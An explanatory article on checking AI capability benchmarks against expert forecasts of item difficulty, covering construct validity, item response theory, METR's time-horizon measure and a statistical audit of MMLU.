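# Using independent expert difficulty forecasts to validate AI capability evaluations

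## What does it mean to check an AI evaluation against expert difficulty forecasts?

An AI capability evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what an AI system can do. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks solved, which people treat as a measure of an ability such as mathematical reasoning or hacking. One way to test that interpretation is to collect difficulty forecasts, which are experts' judgments of how hard each task is, made before any of the tested systems attempts it. Researchers then check whether the systems solved the tasks that the experts rated easy and failed the ones rated hard.

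A benchmark is a fixed evaluation that many models take. In an invented example, three mathematics teachers rank a benchmark's ten algebra problems from easiest to hardest and seal the list. A language model then attempts all ten and solves four, a solve rate of 40%.

Suppose the four are the ones the teachers ranked easiest. There are 210 ways to pick four problems out of ten, so if the model's four successes were unrelated to the ranking, they would be exactly those four about once in 210 tries. Something the teachers noticed in the problems apparently matters for the model too. The score therefore helps predict how the model will do on new problems. It is reasonably likely to solve one that the teachers would rank second or third, but not one they would rank ninth.

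Now suppose the model gets credit for the problems ranked 2, 5, 7 and 10. The score is still 40%, but the model no longer passes the easier problems and fails the harder ones. Perhaps its training data included a worked solution to number 10, which is called contamination. Perhaps it solved number 1 but lost the point because it wrote a fraction where the grading program required a decimal. Or the test may be fine, and either the teachers misjudged the problems or models find different things hard than people do. The mismatch doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to rely on "40% at algebra" yet, and it shows which problems to check first.

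### Why the score is not enough

A score records how a model did on particular items, the individual tasks or questions in an evaluation. People care about a broader claim, that the model has an ability that will show on tasks outside the set. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users want to know whether a model can do mathematics, and so help with their taxes, rather than how it does on any given mathematics benchmark. Kearns lists several reasons a score can misrepresent ability, including contamination, mistakes in the answer key and selective reporting by model providers. Rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can also change results considerably.

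The grading rule alone can badly distort an evaluation's results. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, put 406 questions about Indian financial regulation to twelve models and graded the same answers in more than one way. Under strict text matching, a model that wrote "19,000 crore" where the answer key had "Rs. 19,000 crore" got no credit. One model came last under strict matching but tied for first when Pall also accepted answers that a second AI system judged correct. Its answers were the same both times, so at least one of those rankings is a poor guide to which models understand the regulations.

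An average score also hides how a model's performance varies with difficulty, which is what a check against difficulty forecasts needs to show. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. They note that nobody can use that figure alone to make an informed estimate of the model's chances on a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. The check therefore requires results for each item, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) urges developers to publish routinely.

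Many benchmark authors offer little evidence that scores reflect the ability they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measures what its authors claim. That count is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

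### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluations existed. They wanted to measure attributes such as anxiety and intelligence, which can't be observed directly, and had no unquestioned standard to check their tests against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the founding account of how to validate such tests. It defines a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

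Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. They can do this by deriving more predictions and testing them. If X measures anxiety, its scores should agree with fraternity brothers' judgments of who is tense. If it measures ambition, its scores should correlate with vocational aims, which in the example they don't. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relations around a construct a nomological network. A difficulty forecast adds one relation to that network. If a benchmark measures skill at algebra, the model should fail more often on problems that demand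 more algebra.

Philosophers of measurement disagree about whether such a web is enough. The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a rival account, on which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sides with Cronbach and Meehl about language models, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. A difficulty check can be useful on either account. On Borsboom's, we would expect forecasts and results to agree if the attribute were causing the scores, though agreement falls well short of proving that it does.

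The psychologist Samuel Messick widened the idea of validity in a 1989 handbook chapter. He defined it as a judgment of how far evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores", as quoted by NAGB, the board that sets policy for the main US national school tests. Validity therefore applies to the conclusions people draw from scores, not to the test itself. The same ten algebra problems could support a conclusion about algebra without supporting one about mathematical talent.

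Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two broad ways a conclusion drawn from a test can fail. The test can leave out important parts of the construct. Its items can also be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of poor readers who know the subject, and a comprehension passage that some pupils already know well raises those pupils' scores.

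A difficulty check addresses one part of construct validity, which is whether items are hard or easy for the reasons the test intends. Zhou and colleagues describe how irrelevant features distort difficulty in AI benchmarks. A multiple-choice format lets a model guess, and familiar material lets it rely on memory. Volume can also make an item harder without requiring more quantitative reasoning. For example, an exercise with ten simple additions, graded as correct only if all ten are right, is much harder to pass than a single addition. If experts rank items by the reasoning they require, and models fail in some other order, one of these irrelevant features may be affecting the results.

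Checking a benchmark against expert difficulty forecasts can't reveal that it is too narrow. A benchmark made up entirely of arithmetic, from single digits to long division, could match its forecasts closely and still be a bad test of mathematics. Forecasts and results can also agree for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Experts may call an item hard because it is long, and the model may fail it because long items offer more chances to make mistakes. It helps if the experts record why they think an item is hard. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching people work through a test, since a low mathematics score means something different once an observer sees that the students kept misreading the questions. Reading a model's attempts can serve the same purpose.

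The experts are not the final authority, though. Psychologists first accepted the Binet scale, an early intelligence test, because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments, and they would have rejected it otherwise. By 1955, an intelligence test could be trusted over teachers. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would first rule out a testing error and then ask what had distorted the teachers' view. Most AI evaluations are new enough to resemble the early Binet scale, so an outside judgment is among the best evidence available. But Cronbach and Meehl also warned that the outside judgment is sometimes "no more valid than the test". They imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, a rating that is hardly better evidence than the test score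 it is supposed to validate.

### Three kinds of prior judgment

The most direct kind of forecast is a difficulty estimate for a single item. Evan Chen, who coaches students for mathematical olympiads, rates olympiad problems on the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), which runs from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. Benchmark authors often give their questions coarser labels as they write them. Pall, for example, labelled an item easy if it took one step of extraction from the text, medium if it needed several clauses or a calculation, and hard if it spanned several regulations or involved complex arithmetic.

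Cybersecurity has many severity ratings. A software vendor or a scoring body grades how serious a security flaw is, mainly so that the people who run the software know what to repair first. These grades appeal to evaluators because they often exist before any model has tried to find or exploit the flaw, and because they were assigned for purposes other than testing AI. However, they measure how serious a flaw is, which is different from how difficult it is to find or exploit.

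Forecasters predict scores, such as the best model reaching 60% on a benchmark by the end of the year. A predicted score covers the whole benchmark, so it cannot be used to check whether the model solved the items one would expect. It also depends on the forecaster's views of how hard the tasks are and how fast AI is improving, and either could be wrong.

### What "hard" can refer to

People who call a problem hard may mean that people struggle with it, that models struggle with it, or that solving it would be a great achievement. In security, they may mean that a flaw is dangerous. These four properties can vary separately. An olympiad problem may stump nearly every contestant and have no consequence outside the contest. An important medical question may need only a tedious search through old records. A careless line of code that a beginner could exploit may give an attacker control of a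 server, and a flaw that takes weeks of ingenuity to exploit may expose nothing of value. A model that solves an important problem or finds a severe flaw has therefore not necessarily done something difficult.

The gap between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models has to be measured, and it can be wide. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with human players on the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a word puzzle, using the results of 10,000 solvers per puzzle. The models tended to miss what people missed, but the relationship was loose. The rank correlation between human difficulty and the models' misses ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation.

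*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found even weaker links between human and model difficulty on several standard benchmarks. The study applied item response theory, a family of statistical models that give each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, to the right and wrong answers of thousands of models from a public leaderboard. The resulting difficulties had little or no positive correlation with most human-based indicators, such as school grade or the length of the answer. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they correlated only weakly with expert ratings of easy, medium and hard. These difficulties reflect more than noise in the models' results, because newer models that weren't used to estimate them also did steadily worse as the estimated difficulty rose. Models seem to agree on which items are hard, but on these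 benchmarks their ordering mostly differed from the human one.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between judged and measured difficulty. Judged difficulty is someone's opinion of how hard an item is, while measured difficulty comes from observed attempts, such as the share of people who solve the item or the time they need. *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing measures by whether they rest on judgment or performance, and by whether that judgment or performance comes from people or language models.

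| | Judged | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| By people | Chen's MOHS ratings; the labels of Pall | Results of Spelling Bee solvers |
| By models | A model picks the harder of two problems, as in the method of Ballon and colleagues | Difficulties that Kordi and colleagues estimated from models' answers |

A difficulty forecast, as used here, belongs in the top left cell. Its advantage is that experts can make it before anybody has attempted the item, and even for problems that nobody has solved. Its weakness is that it is an opinion, so the accuracy of such forecasts has to be checked separately against measured difficulty, where that is available.

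Difficulty labels do not always show how they were produced. Easy2Hard-Bench, for example, is a collection of problems with difficulty ratings. According to *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), the ratings for its contest mathematics, programming and chess problems come from human results, while those for its other three subsets come from the results of language models. Checking a new model against those last three tests whether it fails where earlier models failed, which may be worth knowing but is not independent evidence about what the test measures.

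Judged difficulty sometimes predicts the results well. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026), a model's accuracy fell significantly as rated difficulty rose. For the Indian financial questions, however, Pall found that the labels predicted observed difficulty for only three of the twelve models. This real result resembles the scattered one in the invented benchmark and is just as ambiguous. The number of reasoning steps may be a poor guide to what makes a question hard for a model, or the strict grading may have counted formatting errors along with errors of understanding. The hard group also had only 64 items, so chance could have had a large effect.

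### What the check requires

Agreement between forecasts and results supports an evaluation only if the forecasts meet three conditions. First, experts must make them before the tested models attempt the items. Second, the forecasts must not depend on model results. An expert can write down a forecast in advance and still have learned from earlier models what such systems tend to get wrong. Third, the forecasts must carry information about difficulty. If three teachers shuffled the ten algebra problems and sealed the resulting order in an envelope before the test, their list would meet the first two conditions but fail the third.

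## How well do experts judge difficulty, for people and for models?

Experts who forecast difficulty mostly have people in mind. If their forecasts don't match a model's results, the experts may have misjudged which items are hard for people, or different items may be hard for the model. Researchers have studied both problems, but rarely on the same items, so it is often unclear which one explains a poor match.

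### Judging what people find hard

Educational testing has long experience with expert judgments of difficulty, because many examiners use them to set pass marks. In the Angoff method, each member of a panel imagines a candidate who is barely good enough to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of the chances is the pass mark. If the chances on a five-question quiz are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the pass mark is 3 out of 5.

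The method depends on panellists being able to make these estimates. Impara and Plake tested this in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998) by asking 26 teachers to predict how their own students would do on each question of a district science test. The teachers were more accurate about their students as a whole than about the borderline ones, but not very accurate about either. They knew both the material and the people taking the test, an advantage few forecasters have. *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* (Attali et al., 2014) describes the results of most earlier studies of experts' item-by-item ratings as disappointing too.

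Experts misjudge difficulty partly because a question looks easier to someone who knows the answer. They see the key step at once and have to guess how long someone else would search for it. Multiple-choice questions are even harder to judge because their difficulty depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options seem, and experts are the least likely to find them plausible.

People who know the material can finish a task much faster than people who don't. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared how quickly different people fixed problems in the code of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A maintainer who forecast the contractors' times based on their own would have underestimated them by the same factor.

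A similar gap appeared on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems whose annotators estimated how long each would take to solve. Kwa and colleagues found that the estimates for the easiest problems were too low for METR's contractors. The annotators weren't entirely at fault, because they had been told to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Forecasters should therefore say whose time they are estimating, since an estimate of two hours could be right for a maintainer but far too low for a newcomer.

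### Comparing items instead of rating them

Experts seem to judge difficulty better when they compare items with each other. Ballon and colleagues cite Attali and colleagues as evidence that comparisons often produce more reliable difficulty rankings than separate ratings. In the Attali study, judges ranked SAT mathematics questions by difficulty, seven at a time. They were reasonably successful, and there was little variation between judges.

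Comparing problems probably helps because it is a simpler task than rating them. To rate a problem 6 out of 10, a teacher needs their own sense of what a 6 means, and a stricter colleague may rate the same problem an 8. Both can still agree that it is harder than another problem, without having to guess what share of students would solve it.

A statistical model can turn many such choices into a difficulty score for each item. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives item *i* a score β<sub>i</sub> and sets the probability that a judge calls item *i* harder than item *j* at

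$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

If 73 of 100 judges say that problem A is harder than problem B, A's score is about one point higher than B's. If 88 say so, it is about two points higher. The fitting procedure finds the scores that best account for all the choices together, so two problems can get sensible scores even if nobody compared them directly.

The main drawback of comparing items in pairs is the number of comparisons. Ten problems make 45 pairs, which a few teachers could manage, but the 787 reading questions that Ballon and colleagues used make 309,291. Most pairs are unnecessary, though. The scores for the reading questions had nearly settled after 66 comparisons per question, and those for 1,876 algebra problems after 36. The algebra set still took 33,768 comparisons, which were made by language models rather than people. Ranking short sets is less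 work for human experts, because one ordering of seven items settles 21 pairs.

Ballon and colleagues report that their models' scores correlated at 0.80 or more with human difficulty labels for the algebra problems. However, GPT-4o wrote some of the "human" labels, which makes this evidence weaker.

Comparisons show which problems are harder than others, but not whether the whole set is easy, which ratings try to measure. To find that out, the experts would need to include a few items whose solve rates among people are already known. The order is enough for the basic check of whether a model fails the harder items.

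### Estimated and measured times

METR's software tasks allow an unusually direct test of expert estimates, because METR staff estimated how long some of the tasks would take before skilled people were timed doing them. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task estimated at four hours might take anywhere from one hour to sixteen. The true length can't be observed, so METR approximates it with a type of average of successful people's times.

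Estimates of task length can be far off, but timing one person is not much more accurate because people's speeds also vary a lot. Only 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length. Timed attempts can be averaged, though, and on METR's figures for these errors, averaging two would narrow the factor to about two.

Errors of this size matter more when tasks are close in length. If the errors in different estimates are independent, experts would misorder two tasks that actually take one hour and four hours about 18% of the time, but would misorder tasks of one hour and sixteen hours only about 3% of the time. Experts can therefore sort tasks into broad groups quite well, but their ordering of tasks of similar length is unreliable.

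Kwa and colleagues used measured times for most of the 169 tasks in the original set and researchers' estimates for the other 21. But the estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, of which 31 should take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured times for only five of those. A task has no measured time either because nobody attempted it or because nobody who attempted it succeeded, so estimates for the most difficult tasks are the hardest to check.

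Estimates at the top of the range are also likely to be too high. A task gets a 25-hour estimate either because it is very long or because somebody overestimated a shorter one, and very long tasks are rare in the set. This can inflate a strong model's time horizon, which METR defines as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. A rough correction for errors in task length would have reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure in March 2026, by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of that correction.

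Measured times are also flawed, because METR averages only the successful attempts. On the longer tasks in the original set, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If half the people fail a task and the rest finish in an hour, it gets the same length as a task that everybody finishes in an hour, although most people would call the first task harder.

Other fields have similar problems. Mathematicians have doubted their own estimates of how long research problems would take, and security experts disagree over severity scores. Some hacking contests, however, record how long the first team took to solve each challenge.

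### Whether models find the same items hard

Across METR's tasks, models do tend to fail where people need more time. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.80). To calculate a model's time horizon, they fit a curve to its results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

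Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

Much of the strength of the relationship comes from the wide range of task lengths, from one second to 30 hours. The shortest tasks include identifying which of four files is a shell script, while the longest are software projects that would take a professional days. Models would be expected to find those projects harder. Among tasks that take humans similar amounts of time, Kwa and colleagues found wide differences in difficulty for models. Some of this variation came from what they call messiness, which includes features such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of a given length.

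On a narrower benchmark, difficulty ratings can have no clear relationship to model accuracy. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on 150 multiple-choice questions about Arabic grammar, spelling and other language skills. Three annotators labeled each question easy, medium or hard by majority vote. The models' median accuracy was 58% on the easy questions, 50% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, got 73% of the hard questions right but only 50% of the medium ones.

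Zbib and colleagues conclude that models and people find different questions difficult. They suggest that some hard questions use constructions that are common in training data. This may be true, but the results are weak evidence for it. Only 26 questions were rated hard, so the rise from 50% to 54% amounts to one question. With so few questions, chance could easily hide a modest decline. Scores for the two strongest groups of models did fall, from 76% on easy questions to 69% on hard ones.

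The difficulty labels are also doubtful. Linguists wrote the questions, but Zbib and colleagues do not say that the three people who rated their difficulty were experts, or how often the three agreed. Non-expert native speakers had already screened out questions that weren't challenging enough, which must have made the remaining ones more alike in difficulty. Most importantly, the study has no human solve rates, so people may not have found the "hard" questions harder either.

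Comparing whole benchmarks gives better evidence that people and models find different things difficult. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, used published human scores to try to place groups of people on the same capability scale as AI models. It dropped 8 of 38 benchmarks from its main analysis because their order of difficulty for people did not match the order for AI. Many of the mismatches involved common sense, which is easy for nearly everyone but has historically been hard for models. When the lab included all the benchmarks, the average person came out as more capable than experts in a technical field. The lab thinks missing data caused part of this absurd result, since it had no scores for average people on the hardest benchmarks.

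### Rating what an item demands

A single difficulty rating may be too crude. An item can be hard because it requires obscure knowledge or a long chain of logic, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore rated items on 18 separate scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the ability to model other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, with a written description and example items for every level. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and "some B are C" might get a 4 for logic and a 0 for modelling minds.

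Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o made the nearly 290,000 ratings, because people could not realistically have made that many. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.94 across the scales. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a simple program to predict whether the model would answer an item correctly, using the item's ratings on the scales and a further rating of how hard the answer was to guess.

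They scored the predictions by AUROC. If one item that the model solved and one that it failed are picked at random, AUROC is the probability that the program gave the solved item the higher chance of success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Using the model's average score as the prediction for every item gives exactly 0.5, because all items get the same chance.

| Items to predict | From the demand ratings | From the question's text, by a fine-tuned language model |
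|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | Much lower than on familiar tasks |

The ratings kept most of their value on unfamiliar material, while the language model's did not. This is good evidence that people can understand and describe much of what makes an item hard for a model. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models tested, but the overlap probably matters little. Its results were the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 0.88, and Llama-3.1-405B's were almost as predictable, at 0.87.

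However, the result does not show that ordinary expert forecasts work equally well. The program learned from each model's past results how much weight to give each scale, whereas an expert forecasting before any results exist has to guess those weights. Experts could still rate the separate demands of each item in advance and leave the weights to be estimated later.

It is also unclear how well the levels match difficulty for people. Each step up a scale was originally meant to cut the share of people who can solve an item by a factor of about ten. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked this in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, using human results from school assessments such as PISA and from tests of reasoning. They found factors of about 32 for volume (which reflects how long an item takes to complete), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to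 1 for comprehension. A higher comprehension rating therefore made almost no difference to how many people would succeed.

These factors are shaky because Romero and colleagues wanted success rates for the whole world's population and asked language models to extrapolate them from the people who had taken the tests. They tested the method by having models predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's. It worked well on one set of reasoning tests. On TIMSS, an international school assessment, the extrapolation made the estimates worse. The predictions correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup's unadjusted results. Still, the near-flat result for comprehension suggests that a carefully written scale can fail to track what people find hard.

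### Tasks that are unusually hard for AI

In 2026, one researcher looked for what METR's unexpectedly hard tasks have in common, which might explain differences between tasks that human time does not. For each task, the researcher calculated the gap between a model's success rate and the rate its fitted curve predicted, then averaged the gap over four recent models. GPT-5.4 examined each task and answered about 25 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembled those that AI companies train on, and whether it required new ideas.

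The three properties that the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction to that expected. In the wider set, only one property had a significant effect in the expected direction, which was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

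The researcher found the approach unpromising but still believed that AI is much better at some kinds of task than at others. The tasks may have been too similar to show this difference, since all were software problems that a computer could grade. Yes-or-no answers also describe a task only crudely, and the researcher had checked only a few of GPT-5.4's answers. Several causes might also be acting together.

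Errors in the human times can also make a task look unusually easy for AI. Suppose METR lists a task at eight hours when it takes two. Models will solve it more often than the curve predicts, but only because the estimate is wrong. Since 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four and the rest are further off, some of the gaps the researcher was trying to explain probably came from such errors and not from any property of the tasks.

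### What a weak correlation can be blamed on

A weak correlation between forecasts and model results may reflect a narrow range of item difficulty rather than poor judgment by the experts. If tasks were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one minute to 30 hours, estimates with errors of the size METR found would correlate with the true lengths at about 0.90. If the same people estimated only tasks of between one and four hours, the correlation would fall to about 0.36, even though their skill would be no different. Discarding easy items to keep a benchmark challenging has the same effect.

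Two fairly strong correlations can also combine into a weak one. Suppose forecasts correlate at 0.7 with difficulty for people, and difficulty for people correlates at 0.6 with difficulty for models. If the forecasts contain no other information about models, their expected correlation with difficulty for models is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Experts can do better if they notice things that matter especially for models, such as how common similar problems probably are on the internet.

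When expert forecasts don't match a model's results, human results on the same items help show whether the experts misjudged what people find hard or the model differs from people. Expert error cannot explain the loose match in the Spelling Bee comparison, because the difficulties came from players' results rather than expert judgments. AraLingBench has no human results, so we cannot tell whether its annotators misjudged people or the models differ from people, and it is premature to blame the models' "different" sense of difficulty. It would help to have even a few people of the kind the experts had in mind attempt a sample of the items. If the forecasts predict those people's results but not the model's, the explanation must lie with the model or the test.

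## How are forecasts compared with results, and what does a mismatch mean?

Suppose a panel of experts rates eight problems from 1 (easiest) to 8 (hardest), and a language model then attempts each one 20 times. The numbers below are invented. The last three columns come from a statistical model explained later.

| Problem | Expert rating | Solved, out of 20 | Difficulty from results | Difficulty predicted from rating | Predicted solve rate |
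|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 19 | −2.9 | −2.5 | 92% |
| B | 2 | 18 | −2.2 | −1.9 | 87% |
| C | 3 | 8 | 0.4 | −1.3 | 79% |
| D | 4 | 16 | −1.4 | −0.7 | 67% |
| E | 5 | 12 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 53% |
| F | 6 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| G | 7 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 25% |
| H | 8 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 16% |

The simplest comparison groups the problems into tiers by forecast difficulty. The model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at the easy problems (A to C), 63% at the medium ones (D to F) and 18% at the hard ones (G and H). The success rate falls as forecast difficulty rises, but the tiers hide that the model did worse on C, which was forecast to be easy, than on any medium problem.

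A rank correlation uses the whole ordering. Rank the problems once by rating and once by results, take the difference *d* between the two ranks of each problem, and calculate

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of problems. C is third by rating but sixth by results, which adds 9 to the sum of squares. The other problems add 5 between them, so ρ is 0.83. That is a strong correlation, but eight problems are very few. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to nearly 1.

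### From ranks to a model of success

Neither method gives the chance that the language model will solve a particular problem. Item response theory does, with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply the item separates weak test-takers from strong ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If *a* is 1 and ability is one point above difficulty, the chance is 73%. The Rasch model uses the same *a* for every item.

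Researchers usually estimate *b* from the responses, by finding the abilities and difficulties that best account for who solved what. With a single language model this adds little, since *b* is the solve rate on another scale. (The table sets θ at 0 and *a* at 1, so a solve rate of 40% becomes a difficulty of 0.4.) Estimation is more useful with many test-takers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a Rasch analysis of 134 coding systems on the benchmark's 500 tasks. The lab held back a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.941.

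Estimated difficulties don't involve the experts at all, however. To bring them in, an evaluator can predict *b* from their ratings. The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973, makes difficulty a weighted sum of features of the item:

$$b_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_{i1} + \beta_2 X_{i2} + \dots$$

The *X*s can be ratings of how much knowledge or logic an item needs, or a single overall rating, as in the table. The weights β are fitted to the results. For the eight problems, the best-fitting line is *b* = −3.1 + 0.60 × rating, so each extra rating point lowers the odds of success by about 45%.

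In Fischer's version, two items with the same ratings must be equally difficult. Later versions add an error term ε<sub>i</sub> to the sum, which lets each item be harder or easier than its ratings imply. The typical size of ε shows how much the experts missed, and its values for individual items help identify which ones to investigate. For C, ε is 1.7. C's ratings imply a solve rate of 79%, and at that rate the language model would solve eight or fewer out of 20 less than one time in 1,000. The model also did worse than predicted on G, but a result that low would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so there is much less reason to investigate G.

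METR's time-horizon curve is similar to the version without an error term, but it sets each task's difficulty by how long the task takes humans instead of learning it from the results. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that if the sampled tasks happened to be hard for their length, every model's horizon would be lower. They are therefore more confident in the trend than in any particular model's horizon.

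A weight in such a model doesn't prove that the feature makes items harder, because the feature could just be correlated with something else that does. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) tested for causes by having a language model propose explanations for why some questions were harder than others, then editing questions to add or remove the proposed cause. The measured difficulty changed in the expected direction. Experts could test their own reasons for a rating in the same way.

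### How much agreement to expect

Noise puts a ceiling on the correlation between ratings and results. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when somebody repeats it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two experts rate the same items independently and their ratings correlate at 0.5, the reliability of one expert's ratings is about 0.5. Random errors in either list weaken the observed correlation:

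$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of ratings} \times \text{reliability of solve rates}}$$

Suppose the experts' underlying judgments correlate at 0.8 with how hard the items are for the model. If the reliability is 0.5 for the ratings and 0.9 for the solve rates, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.54. Someone who expected a correlation near 1 would wrongly conclude that the experts or the evaluation had failed.

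Averaging ratings from three independent, equally reliable experts would raise the reliability of the ratings from 0.5 to 0.75 and the expected correlation to 0.66. If the solve rates in the table are the language model's true chances, measuring them with 20 attempts per problem gives a reliability of about 0.9, compared with 0.34 for a single attempt. With one expert and one attempt per problem, the expected correlation drops to 0.33.

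Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. This is risky when the reliabilities are low or uncertain, and can give a result above 1. The formula corrects only for independent random errors. If every expert underestimates the difficulty of the same unfamiliar type of problem, their ratings will be reliable but still wrong. A narrow range of difficulty also lowers the correlation, for reasons unrelated to noise.

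### The MMLU audit

MMLU is a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to law. Developers usually report one overall score. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (September 2026), Paquin and Jain used a linear logistic test model with an error term to ask whether the same features make questions hard in science and mathematics as in other subjects. If the features affect difficulty differently in the two groups, a single score may mix different abilities.

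Paquin and Jain first estimated the difficulty of every question from about 14 million answers by 1,000 openly available language models. When they split the models at random into two groups of 500, the difficulties estimated from the two groups correlated at 0.992, which implies a reliability of 0.996 for the full set. Noise in the estimates therefore barely limits how well anything could predict them.

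A program then measured nine features of each question's text, including the longest chain of reasoning operations, the rarity of the words, the distance between grammatically linked words and the share of words that name particular people, places or things. No expert rated the questions, so the audit tests the method, not expert forecasts. Paquin and Jain fitted the weights separately for the 3,153 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and the 10,889 others, using the division MMLU's designers had made.

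| What predicts difficulty | Variation explained, all questions | STEM | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| The nine text features | 3.3% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| A small language model's encoding of the question and answer options | 12.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| The subject alone | 13.5% | 12.5% | 12.0% |

The features explained little of the difficulty anywhere. Features of the answer options explained about twice as much as the nine features of the question. In particular, questions were harder when the best wrong option closely resembled the right one. Paquin and Jain treat the small language model's result as an upper limit on what can be learned from the text, but a more capable reader, or an expert, might learn more.

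The weights differed between the two groups, but the strength of the evidence depends on the statistical method. Counting every question as independent evidence would give p ≈ 10<sup>−25</sup>. But questions within a subject share topics and often sources, so 57, the number of subjects, is a more realistic sample size. Allowing for this raises p to 0.0009, and the strictest method gives 0.06. Under that method, only one of the nine features, the share of named things, had a significantly different weight on its own. In STEM, an increase of one standard deviation in this share went with an increase of 0.14 standard deviations in difficulty. In the other subjects, it made almost no difference.

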